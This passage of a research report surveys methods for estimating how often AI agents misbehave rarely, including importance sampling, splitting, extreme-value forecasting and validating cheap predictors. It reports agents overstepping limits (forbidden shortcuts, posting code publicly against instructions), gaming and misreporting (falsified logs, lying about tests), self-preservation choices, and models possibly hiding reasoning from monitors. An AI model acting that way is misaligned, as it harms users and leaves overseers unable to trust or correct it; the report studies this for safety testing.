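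Early prediction of individual runs is harder to use because there are so few examples of bad behavior to learn from. On the runs in *Instrumental Choices*, a classifier that always predicted good behavior would be right 94.9% of the time but would miss every case of misbehavior. EarlyEval was right about as often on the SWE-bench runs it stopped. A tester would also need to know a predictor's sensitivity, the share of bad runs it catches, and measuring that takes many completed runs in which agents misbehaved.

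A more serious problem is that the result of a task can become clear before the agent has finished acting. In the file-path example, stopping at step 23 gives the right score for the repair. But if the agent had deleted someone else's files at step 30 or lied about its tests in the final summary, the shortened record wouldn't show it. Cutting failing runs short may be even worse, because the repeated errors and lack of progress that help the failure classifier recognize them may also lead an agent to try a forbidden shortcut. Most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* came after the agent had tried the official procedure. Shi and colleagues measured only whether agents solved their tasks, so their results don't show how much late misbehavior EarlyEval would miss.

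A tester could safely stop a run after clear misbehavior, since that run's result is already known. But if 5% of runs contain misbehavior, this shortens at most 5% of them. To stop apparently clean runs as well, the tester would have to check what usually happens after the stopping point, for instance by letting a random sample of those runs continue. If 100 of them finished without incident, the rate of late misbehavior could still be as high as 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 completed runs, as many as the tester would have needed without early stopping.

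## Can the rate of a rare behavior be estimated without waiting for it?

Statisticians can estimate the chance of an event they are unlikely to observe directly, and researchers have begun adapting their methods to language models. Wu and Hilton formalized the problem as low-probability estimation. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton originally asked how often a small model, given random text, would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. For some tokens, this happened about once in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight kinds of text.

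Waiting for a rare behavior to appear often enough to estimate its rate isn't feasible with long agent runs. Importance sampling instead makes the behavior common and corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting builds up to the behavior in stages, and extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from the worst cases in a small sample.

### Importance sampling

A hypothetical agent misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 runs, deleting a log in 9 and copying a password in 1. A tester alters the agent so that it deletes the log in 45% of runs and copies the password in 5%. Both kinds of misbehavior are now 500 times as common, so each case should count as 1/500 of a case. If 50 of 100 runs go wrong, the estimated rate is 50 × (1/500) ÷ 100 = 0.001, which matches the original agent's rate. The standard error is about 10% of that rate. Getting the same precision from the original agent would take about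 100,000 runs.

In general, let P(x) be the chance that the original model produces trajectory x, and Q(x) the chance that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the trajectory contains the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The tester draws n trajectories from the altered model and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, because the altered model produces each trajectory with probability Q(x), and Q(x) then cancels:

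Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) = Σ P(x) · h(x) = p.

This works only if the altered model has some chance of producing every bad trajectory that the original could produce. If that chance is tiny, the average over many tests is still correct, but a tester usually runs only one, and its estimate can be far off. Suppose the altered model copies the password in half its runs but deletes the log only once in 100,000. Each password case then has a weight of 0.0002, and a log deletion would have a weight of 90. A test of 100 runs will almost certainly contain about 50 password cases and no deletions, which gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. About one test in 1,000 will include a deletion, and its estimate will be roughly 90%.

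Yang and colleagues, whose work on one-in-a-billion failures came up earlier, express the problem as a formula. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate, is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where r is how often the altered model misbehaves and χ² measures how unevenly it has amplified the different ways of misbehaving. In the good example r is 0.5 and χ² is zero, which gives the 10% error. In the bad one r is still about 0.5, but χ² is about 40,500, and the standard error is 28 times the rate itself. The tester wouldn't know this, because all the weights in a typical sample would be identical.

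Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried importance sampling on five open models and 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They began with direct sampling. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

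To alter a model, Angell and colleagues recorded its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and took the difference between the averages. Adding a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it writes, which is called activation steering, makes harmful answers more likely. They could also blend the altered model's choices with the original's at every token, or return control to the original after the opening tokens. Both adjustments keep the weights that correct for the alteration from growing too large. Estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers by the original model. Angell and colleagues put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times, with 500 answers enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, though, 10,000 answers from the original model contain only about one harmful case, so this check is weakest for the rarest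 behaviors, for which the saving would be most useful.

They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore isn't a good guide to the rate for another.

### Training a model to misbehave naturally

Steering requires examples of the behavior, which may be unavailable if the behavior is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the altered model with a method they call Iterative Unalignment. At each step, the model generates 128 outputs. Training then strengthens a signal that tends to accompany the event, such as the probability of a target word, and penalizes any departure from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases if the weights become too uneven. The aim is a model that misbehaves often, but in the same ways and proportions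 as the original does when it misbehaves.

They tested this on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a given word in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such a harmless event because they could find its true rate even when the word never appeared. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, including those it doesn't write, so the researchers could add up these probabilities along ordinary outputs. This gave them reliable reference rates down to one in a billion.

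Some words appear in only one of every 10 million to 100 million 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. To estimate the rates of such words within a factor of ten 95% of the time, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 outputs, while direct sampling needed 92 million. Even counting the compute used to train the method, direct sampling took about 950 times as much. The method needed about four times as many outputs for Gemma-2 as for GPT-2 Small on events of similar rarity, so it may become harder to use as models grow.

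For more common events, training takes more computing than it saves. Yang and colleagues estimated how often GPT-2 Small would write "the", "was" and "and" in that order within ten tokens, which happens about once in 390 outputs. Their method used 59 times as much computing as direct sampling. For similar three-word events, it used the same amount as direct sampling when the event occurred roughly once in 30,000 outputs, and 1/35 as much at once in 800,000. When the three words could come in any order, it used at best 1/11 as much, because the altered model had to cover more ways the event could happen.

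A tester without access to a model's weights can't steer or retrain it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's outputs. The researchers start with a complete text, cut it at a random point, and have the model write a new ending. They then accept or reject the new version using a rule that favors texts with more extreme scores, by a factor they can later remove. They repeat this with several strengths of that preference and combine the results to estimate the original distribution, including its rare extremes.

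They applied the method to TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often its 100-token continuations would be very hard to read. One of the extreme texts repeats "ru" dozens of times. With about 400 million tokens for each approach, the method could estimate rates orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. But there were no independent reference rates to check estimates that low. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on words with known rates, it never produced a word rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

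### Splitting

Splitting leaves the model as it is. The tester defines a series of stages on the way to the event and writes its probability as

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each factor is the chance of reaching a stage for runs that have reached the one before. Six stages with a chance of 1 in 10 each make an event with a chance of 1 in a million.

Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs and 110 reach the first stage. The tester copies those 110 until there are 1,000 again, lets the copies continue independently, counts how many reach the second stage, and repeats the process through six stages. If the fractions that reach each stage are 11%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 8% and 10%, the estimated rate of the behavior is their product, 0.95 in a million. This takes 6,000 partial runs. If the results at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and direct sampling would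 need over 18 million runs to match it. In practice, copies share a history, so they are less informative than fresh runs.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible version that physicists developed for simulating proteins. For example, 100 half-written stories might each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them have turned menacing. The algorithm copies the menacing stories until there are 50 and discards harmless ones until 50 remain. The two menacing stories had a total weight of 0.02, which is split equally among the 50, so each now has a weight of 0.0004. If three of these turn out toxic and no other stories do, the estimated rate of toxic stories is 3 × 0.0004 = 0.12%.

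The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, because each group's total weight stays the same and the original model writes every continuation. But bad groups can make the estimate very imprecise. Liu and colleagues had TinyStories-33M continue a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet, and estimated that a classifier would rate the result as toxic about once in 80,000 times. Grouping unfinished stories at random made the method about a fifth as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping them by their toxicity so far made it about two-fifths as efficient, since a story that will become toxic may look harmless at the start. The best arrangement, which grouped stories by the model's internal activity early on and by toxicity later, was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling.

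That is a modest saving, and the comparison with other methods is less clear than it looks. Liu and colleagues report that their best estimates were within 1% to 4% of the true rate. But they estimated the true rate from about a million direct samples, only about 13 of which were toxic stories, so it could easily be off by a quarter. The spread of the estimates is better evidence, and by that measure the method of Angell and colleagues was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling on this story. A saving of 10 to 20 times on one kind of event may not carry over to another.

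On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of Weighted Ensemble was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for steering. These events were fairly common, at 0.25% to 3.8%, and each comparison used only five repetitions.

Weighted Ensemble has an advantage when testers change the definition of misbehavior. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after they had finished sampling, which made the event nearly seven times as common. The estimates based on internal activity were still within about 2% of the new reference rate. The importance-sampling methods were off by about 60%, because their altered models had concentrated on outputs that met the old definition.

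Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. They estimate how often the original event occurs, in which a given token becomes the model's top choice. Each stage requires that token's score to be closer to the highest score of any other token. At each stage they keep the patterns of internal activity that have come closest, copy them, and make small random changes. They tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for single tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

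Parulekar and Liu's estimates centered closer to the truth than those of the main alternative, which tended to be too high, but they varied more from token to token. Importance sampling over input texts often found no cases and returned zero. Which estimator is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety tester might, the alternative that overestimated did better. Their method also has a bias that more computing won't remove, because it draws patterns from a fitted distribution and some may not correspond to any text a model could receive.

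*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) develops a similar product of probabilities for models whose internals the tester can't see. It chooses stages of increasing severity as the sampling proceeds. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) steers unfinished outputs using the final event itself. Liu and colleagues compared their method with this one and one other importance-sampling method.

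### Extreme-value forecasting

The methods so far estimate how often a model misbehaves in one situation, but a company also needs to know what will happen across the many situations its customers create. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior. They then forecast the highest of these probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

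They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to a larger n. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p for the worst of n queries shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

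For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the top 1% of queries in a sample of 1,000 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 1,000. As powers of ten, the exponent goes from −4 to −3, so it is multiplied by 0.75 when the queries are ten times rarer. Applying that factor twice more gives −2.25 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about −1.69 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about 2%. If the worst query in the sample had a probability of 2 in 1,000 instead, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would be about 6%. Using ten points makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which queries are in the sample.

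Their test of misaligned choices is the closest of these studies to a test of dispositions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the same model answered two-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights or important information elsewhere. One question was whether to make changes that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest chance of a misaligned choice under any single prompt in sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

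On individual questions, the forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In the important cases, where no prompt in the sample made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 points and the simpler method by 18. When the researchers averaged answers over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

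They also forecast what share of prompts would make the model choose the misaligned answer, again from samples in which none did. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.05 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 12,000. If the true share were 1 in 10,000, a forecast with an error of about 11 times might be 1 in 900 or 1 in 110,000. That could still help a developer decide where to look.

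Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match its behavior in open-ended work. The warning is worth taking seriously because models in the earlier example called a tool unsafe and then used it.

The forecasts covered deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the sample. In tests of whether models would reveal how to make dangerous substances, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. The method requires fewer queries, but the tester still has to measure a small probability for each one. For most of these tests, the researchers chose one specific harmful output and read its probability from the model in a single pass. When they counted any output containing the key information, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query.

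Agent runs have no such shortcut. Running each of 1,000 situations 100 times would cost about $4.8 million at the earlier stand-in price of $48.40 per run. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the worst, or using importance sampling to measure each query. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling for harmful requests, and could then predict average and worst-case harm on requests they hadn't measured.

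Forecasting also assumes that the sample and the deployment contain the same mix of situations. If the sample lacks one kind of situation, the line through the ten worst cases carries no information about it. Anthropic's tests before release, for example, did not include the badly configured cybersecurity exercises.

### Why long agent runs are harder

The published tests used much shorter outputs than an agent produces:

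| Study | What it estimated | Models | Output | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers | Five open models | One answer | 10–20 times fewer answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Given words, profanity | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | 10–50 tokens | Over 800 times less computing for very rare words on GPT-2 Small |
| Dorman and colleagues | Hard-to-read or improbable text | TinyStories-8M | 100 tokens | Much rarer events for the same number of tokens |
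| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories, harmful answers | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | One story or answer | About 2 times at best on the story described above |
| Parulekar and Liu | A given next token | Models of 1–4 layers | One token | Compared mainly with other estimators |
| Jones and colleagues | Dangerous information, misaligned choices | Claude 3 and 3.5 models | Mostly one set output or choice | Up to about 1,000 times fewer queries |

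By comparison, the agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench and 33 on command-line tasks, and some runs had 200 steps. A single step can easily contain more than 50 tokens.

Length is a serious problem for importance sampling because the weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per token:

P(x)/Q(x) = (P₁/Q₁) × (P₂/Q₂) × … × (P_L/Q_L).

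Suppose each factor varies independently by about 5%. The number of runs needed then grows by a factor of roughly e^(0.0025L), where L is the number of tokens. The increase is 13% at 50 tokens, about 150-fold at 2,000 and about 270,000-fold at 5,000. In the invented 400-round run at the beginning, the model wrote 200,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues found that their savings held up between 10 and 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but those outputs are far shorter than that run.

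Tool results don't add to the problem, because once the agent has requested an action, the environment's response is equally likely under either model and cancels out. Tokens from the original model also have a factor of exactly 1. A tester could therefore use the altered model for just the few steps where misbehavior might occur, much as Angell and colleagues altered only the opening of an answer. But the tester would have to recognize those steps in advance, and the method would barely amplify misbehavior that followed some other kind of event.

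Training the altered model is expensive too. Iterative Unalignment used 38,400 outputs for each word, and at $48.40 per run, that many runs would cost nearly $1.9 million before the estimate began. A tester who only wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would do better with a direct test of 3,000 runs, about one-thirteenth as many.

Splitting has no weights that multiply token by token and needs no training, but it has to restart runs from the middle. To restart a story, the model needs only the text so far. An agent has also changed files, started programs and perhaps written to a database, so each copy of the run needs its own copy of these as they were at the moment of the split. A tester can save the state of a self-contained virtual machine, but not that of a public website or a person who has already received the agent's email.

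Restarting a run halfway through also saves less than half the cost. If the scaffold keeps the whole history, about 75% of the re-reading happens in the second half, so the re-reading for ten copies started at the midpoint costs about as much as for seven and a half complete runs.

A tester then needs a measure of progress toward misbehavior, and the story about the cabinet shows how important that measure is. Agents may give little early warning. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested whether agents' uncertainty during long research tasks could predict a wrong answer. Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, confidence at the final step was 15 points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. Earlier signals were of limited use, and the final step is too late for a restart. Those failures were honest mistakes, so an agent that plans to misbehave might show signs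 sooner, but an agent might also misbehave without planning to.

Testers could define the stages by hand. In *Instrumental Choices*, the earlier study of shortcuts, the natural stages are that the official procedure fails, the agent notices the shortcut, and the agent takes it. But in nine of the confirmed cases the agent hadn't tried the official procedure first, so multiplying the probabilities of these stages would leave those cases out. Weighted Ensemble would count them, because it adds up the weight of every bad run, whatever stages the run passed through.

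The factors also have to be conditional on the earlier stages, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains for the related problem of an agent's reliability. Suppose the official procedure fails in 10% of runs, and 2% of all runs end in a shortcut, always after such a failure. The second factor should then be 20%, the share of runs with a failure that end in a shortcut. Multiplying 10% by 2% instead would give 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Such errors are especially likely with agents because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

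Defining an event may be easier than measuring progress toward it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data, where it is clear whether the deletion happened even if there is no obvious way to score how close the agent came. They suggest guiding the search with something the event requires. If the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command, training could raise the probability of the command alone. Many of the resulting runs would lack the permissions and count as zero, which only wastes money. A signal that missed some routes to the event would be worse, because the estimate could then be far too low.

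These methods estimate how often the judge would flag the original model's runs, so they can't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good runs, the estimate will be about 1 in 1,000 or higher, even if the agent misbehaves only once in a million runs. People can check the flagged runs, but importance sampling and splitting are designed to produce many of them.

It is also hard to confirm that an estimate for a long task is right. Yang and colleagues calculate that measuring a one-in-a-billion rate to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs. A more realistic check would use short agent tasks and a less rare behavior. At 18 cents per run, as in *Instrumental Choices*, 100,000 direct runs would cost $18,000. A behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about ten times, enough to tell whether a cheaper estimate was within a factor of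 two or three. The check would also show whether importance sampling and splitting work at all when the output is a series of actions in a changing environment.

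## When are cheap predictors needed, and what must they show first?

Nobody has yet shown that rare-event estimation works on long agent runs, so testers who want to rule out a rare behavior in those runs must use direct tests or find a cheap predictor. The argument that they need predictors is based on the premises that each long run is expensive, that rarer behaviors require more runs, and that testers have limited money and time. If all three hold, then for any budget there is a rate below which direct tests alone can't support a claim.

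By the rule of three, a tester with a budget B and a cost c per run can rule out rates above

p = 3c/B.

At $48.40 per run, a stand-in price taken from a capability benchmark, $150,000 is enough to rule out incident rates above about 1 in 1,000, and $1 million is enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 6,900. If customers ran an agent 2 million times a day, a rate of 1 in 6,900 would still mean about 290 incidents daily. The $1 million pays for about 20,700 three-hour runs, and finishing them in five days would require running more than 500 agents around the clock.

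### Replies to the argument

Developers can pay far more than outsiders, which weakens the premise that budgets are limited. Hugging Face points out that the cost of evaluation still looks small next to the $50–100 million cost of training a leading model. But the $1 million in the example above is already 1% of $100 million, and spending $10 million would lower the limit only to about 1 in 69,000.

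Developers may also need to test a model many times. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught some recent incidents, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. A developer who split a $1 million testing budget evenly across ten versions could rule out only rates above about 1 in 690 for each version.

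Falling prices weaken the argument that runs are too expensive for direct testing, and short tasks are already cheap enough. Runs in *Instrumental Choices*, the study of agents' shortcuts, cost 18 cents each. At that price, $1 million would pay for over 5 million runs, enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 1.8 million. To rule out a rate of one in a million on long tasks for the same money, each run would have to cost 33 cents, less than a hundredth of the price assumed for a long run. Tasks are also getting longer as agents improve.

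The premise about rarity applies only when the tester has to rule out a very low rate, and a weaker claim is enough for some decisions. A developer planning 10,000 monitored runs by its own staff might accept ten minor incidents, or 1 in 1,000 runs. The $150,000 above pays for enough tests to rule out any higher rate.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision of this kind. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a new monitor, and then restored limited access. In one incident, the model posted a result to a public code repository after its user had told it to post only to Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the result and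 used it in their own work. The harm was slight, but a company can't rely on limited use to reveal an action so damaging that it must not happen even once.

The argument for predictors is strongest when tasks are long, failures are rare and the harms are severe. Even then, it shows only that direct tests are inadequate, and a predictor could be inadequate too.

Results from cheap tests may carry over to other situations. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models in 904 conversational scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others, so a cheap test of a common behavior might help forecast a rarer one. The exception was self-preservation, where scores tended to fall as general alignment scores rose. A forecast based on the general score would therefore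 have been wrong about one of the behaviors that safety testers worry about most.

The pattern also covers models with a wide range of average scores, from 2.92 to 4.66 out of 5. The top two, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, differed by 0.01. A general score that separates a careful model from a careless one may be of little use for predicting which of two careful models is more likely to do something dangerous.

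### What counts as validation

To validate a predictor for this purpose, a tester has to state the criterion, fix the forecasts in advance, check them on models that weren't used to build the predictor, and report the misses.

The criterion has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it occurred. For example, "The agent is deceptive" is too vague, but "The agent reports passing tests that it did not run, in more than 1% of three-hour coding runs" is specific enough. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations similarly asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing and give evidence that the result is valid. A direct test is a natural criterion, but it only approximates real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) attributes the weak link between ordinary evaluation results and behavior in deployment to gaps in coverage, unrepresentative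 prompts and models that recognize tests.

Agreement between two cheap tests doesn't show that either one predicts high-stakes behavior in real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked models by how often they misbehaved when continuing old public chats. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. They suggest two explanations. Misbehavior in the chats may reflect a general tendency that extends to high-stakes behavior, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as overconfidence and poor instruction-following. The agreement can't show which explanation is right, because neither test measures high-stakes behavior in real use.

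Testers should record their forecasts, including the threshold for raising an alarm, before they see the results of the direct tests. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the predictor until it fits those results. An agent in the EVALBUILDER experiments did this with a cheap test, which then did much worse when the same models answered again.

When testers want to forecast how a new model will behave, the number of models they have checked the predictor on matters more than the number of runs. A predictor checked on 10,000 runs from three models has had only three chances to be wrong about a model. Random guessing would rank three models correctly one time in six, and five models one time in 120. The predictor should also beat a simple forecast, such as assuming the new model will behave like the previous one.

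The main experiment by Sheahan and Carroll comes closer to meeting these standards than most. They measured how often each of 19 problems occurred in real ChatGPT conversations, using at least about 200,000 conversations for each of five OpenAI models. To predict those rates, they measured how often the same models produced the problems when continuing about 100,000 of the old chats. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

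The researchers also reported where the method failed. For the six problems most closely tied to work by agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. A single average over all 19 problems would have hidden this. The study is also limited as a validation because it made the comparison after the fact, with five models already in use, although the researchers had little to adjust because the forecast was simply the rate in the old chats. The same AI judge graded both sets of conversations, so any misbehavior it consistently overlooked would be missing from both the forecast and the results used to check it.

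Outsiders usually can't see the records they would need for such a check. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which the research organization's staff will work at OpenAI to find out how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

### Sensitivity, false alarms and base rates

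Suppose a tester has 1,000 situations in which to place an agent, and the agent would behave dangerously in 20 of them. A cheap predictor catches 90% of the dangerous cases, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The predictor catches 18 of the 20 dangerous cases, but only 27% of the 67 cases it flags are dangerous. The other 49 flagged cases are just 5% of the safe cases, but they outnumber the dangerous ones because safe cases are so much more common. The flags are still useful, because a flagged case is over 13 times as likely to be dangerous as a case chosen at random. The 2 missed cases are the more serious problem, since nothing distinguishes them from the 931 safe cases that also weren't flagged.

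If dangerous cases were rarer, a smaller share of the same predictor's flags would be correct. With 2 dangerous cases in 1,000 instead of 20, about 3.5% of its flags would be correct. With 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 flag in 500 would be. The share of dangerous cases, called the base rate, is often what the tester is trying to find out, so the tester can't know in advance how likely a flag is to be correct. A study that reports the share of flags that were correct must also report the base rate, or readers can't apply the result to another set of cases.

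Overall accuracy is even less useful, as it was for classifiers that stop runs early. The predictor in the table gets 949 of the 1,000 cases right, but one that never flagged anything would get 980 right.

Testers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% but reduced sensitivity to 70%, the tester would have about 24 flags to check, 14 of them correct, and would miss 6 dangerous cases. Whether that is better depends on how much harm a miss would do, so a validation study should report results at several thresholds.

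### The circularity

How would the tester know that the predictor's sensitivity is 90%? Measuring it takes cases already known to be dangerous. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of catching all of n independent dangerous cases is sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 95%, the tester needs enough cases that a predictor at exactly 95% would be unlikely to catch them all:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

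That means the predictor must catch all of 59 known dangerous cases. If it misses one, the tester needs 93 cases in total, with no other miss. Showing that sensitivity exceeds 99% takes 299 cases with no miss. A good predictor can also fail the test by chance. One with a true sensitivity of 98% has only about a 30% chance of catching all 59.

The tester has to find those dangerous cases without using the predictor. Directly testing only the 67 flagged cases in the table would confirm 18 dangerous cases but would not find the 2 the predictor missed. Testing another 100 cases, chosen at random from the unflagged ones, would have only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one of those 2.

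Finding the cases by direct testing brings back the expense that the predictor was supposed to avoid. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, collecting 59 examples takes about 59,000 runs, or $2.9 million at $48.40 per run. Once validated, the predictor could still save money on later models if it kept working.

Examples of common misbehavior on short tasks are much cheaper to collect. *Instrumental Choices* produced 86 cases for about $300, but a few models and tasks accounted for most of them, so they aren't 86 independent checks. Most are also unauthorized shortcuts in half-hour tasks, and a predictor that recognizes those may not recognize sabotage on the third day of a project.

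### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can get around the shortage by training models to misbehave. These models are often called model organisms. Because the researchers chose the bad behavior, they know which behavior should be found and can count the misses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) used such models to test AI agents that investigate other models. In 42% of attempts, one agent uncovered the goal that a model had been trained to hide. Another found 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had implanted in test models. With only ten behaviors, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%.

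Sixty runs don't necessarily provide the 59 independent cases. Suppose a tester runs each of six altered models ten times, and the results within a model have a correlation of 0.5. The correction for correlated runs given earlier reduces the 60 runs to the equivalent of about 11 independent ones. Catching all 60 would then show only that sensitivity exceeds about 76%.

The larger uncertainty is how closely these models resemble ones that go wrong without researchers causing it. The way researchers implant a behavior affects how easy it is to find. Auditors have had more success with models trained on invented documents than with models trained on demonstrations, and extra training to resist questioning makes the behavior harder to uncover. Measured sensitivity therefore depends partly on the training method, and nobody knows which method, if any, produces models like those that go wrong on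 their own.

Some natural failures look quite different from the deliberate ones. In some earlier experiments, researchers trained models on narrow sets of bad examples, and the models took on a broadly villainous persona. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training and saw high rates of misbehavior in several test scenarios. They found no sign of such a persona in o3, and often couldn't tell from its written reasoning why it had misbehaved. A detector trained to recognize the persona might well have missed o3's misbehavior.

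Researchers can also implant only behaviors they have thought of. GPT-5.1 developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which it superficially used web search as a calculator. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to build a test model with that habit.

Real incidents are a better match, but there are few of them, and a company knows only about those someone noticed. They are also hard to reproduce. When OpenAI tried out the new monitor by replaying situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, the model didn't always repeat the bad action.

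Deliberately trained models are therefore more useful for rejecting predictors than for approving them. A predictor that can't detect a crude implanted behavior is unlikely to detect a subtle natural one. To make a passing result more informative, a tester could build the predictor on models altered by some training recipes, test it on models altered by others, and then add any available natural cases to the test.

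### How a validated predictor can stop working

*A new model generation.* When OpenAI's earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The new long-running model often kept trying, and in the incident with the public repository it worked for about an hour before it found a way through. A short test could have predicted the earlier models' behavior well, because they would give up early however much time they had. The same test might have shown nothing unusual about the new model. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match real runs in length as well as content, which would remove much of the saving from short tests.

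*Training against the predictor.* If developers reward a model for passing a test, the model may learn to pass it without changing in the way they wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model may get better at avoiding detection if developers train it against its written reasoning or against probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal activity. In one of their scenarios, where an agent is under pressure to falsify a log, the rate of misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of capability training and the release of o3. The share of runs in which the model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about grading and monitoring. A predictor that relied on the written reasoning would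 have shown an improvement in either case.

Selection can have a similar effect even if the model never trains on the test. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises this problem in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. If a developer keeps testing versions of a model and adjusting the training until one passes, the released version is certain to have passed, so the pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries 20 of them and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes.

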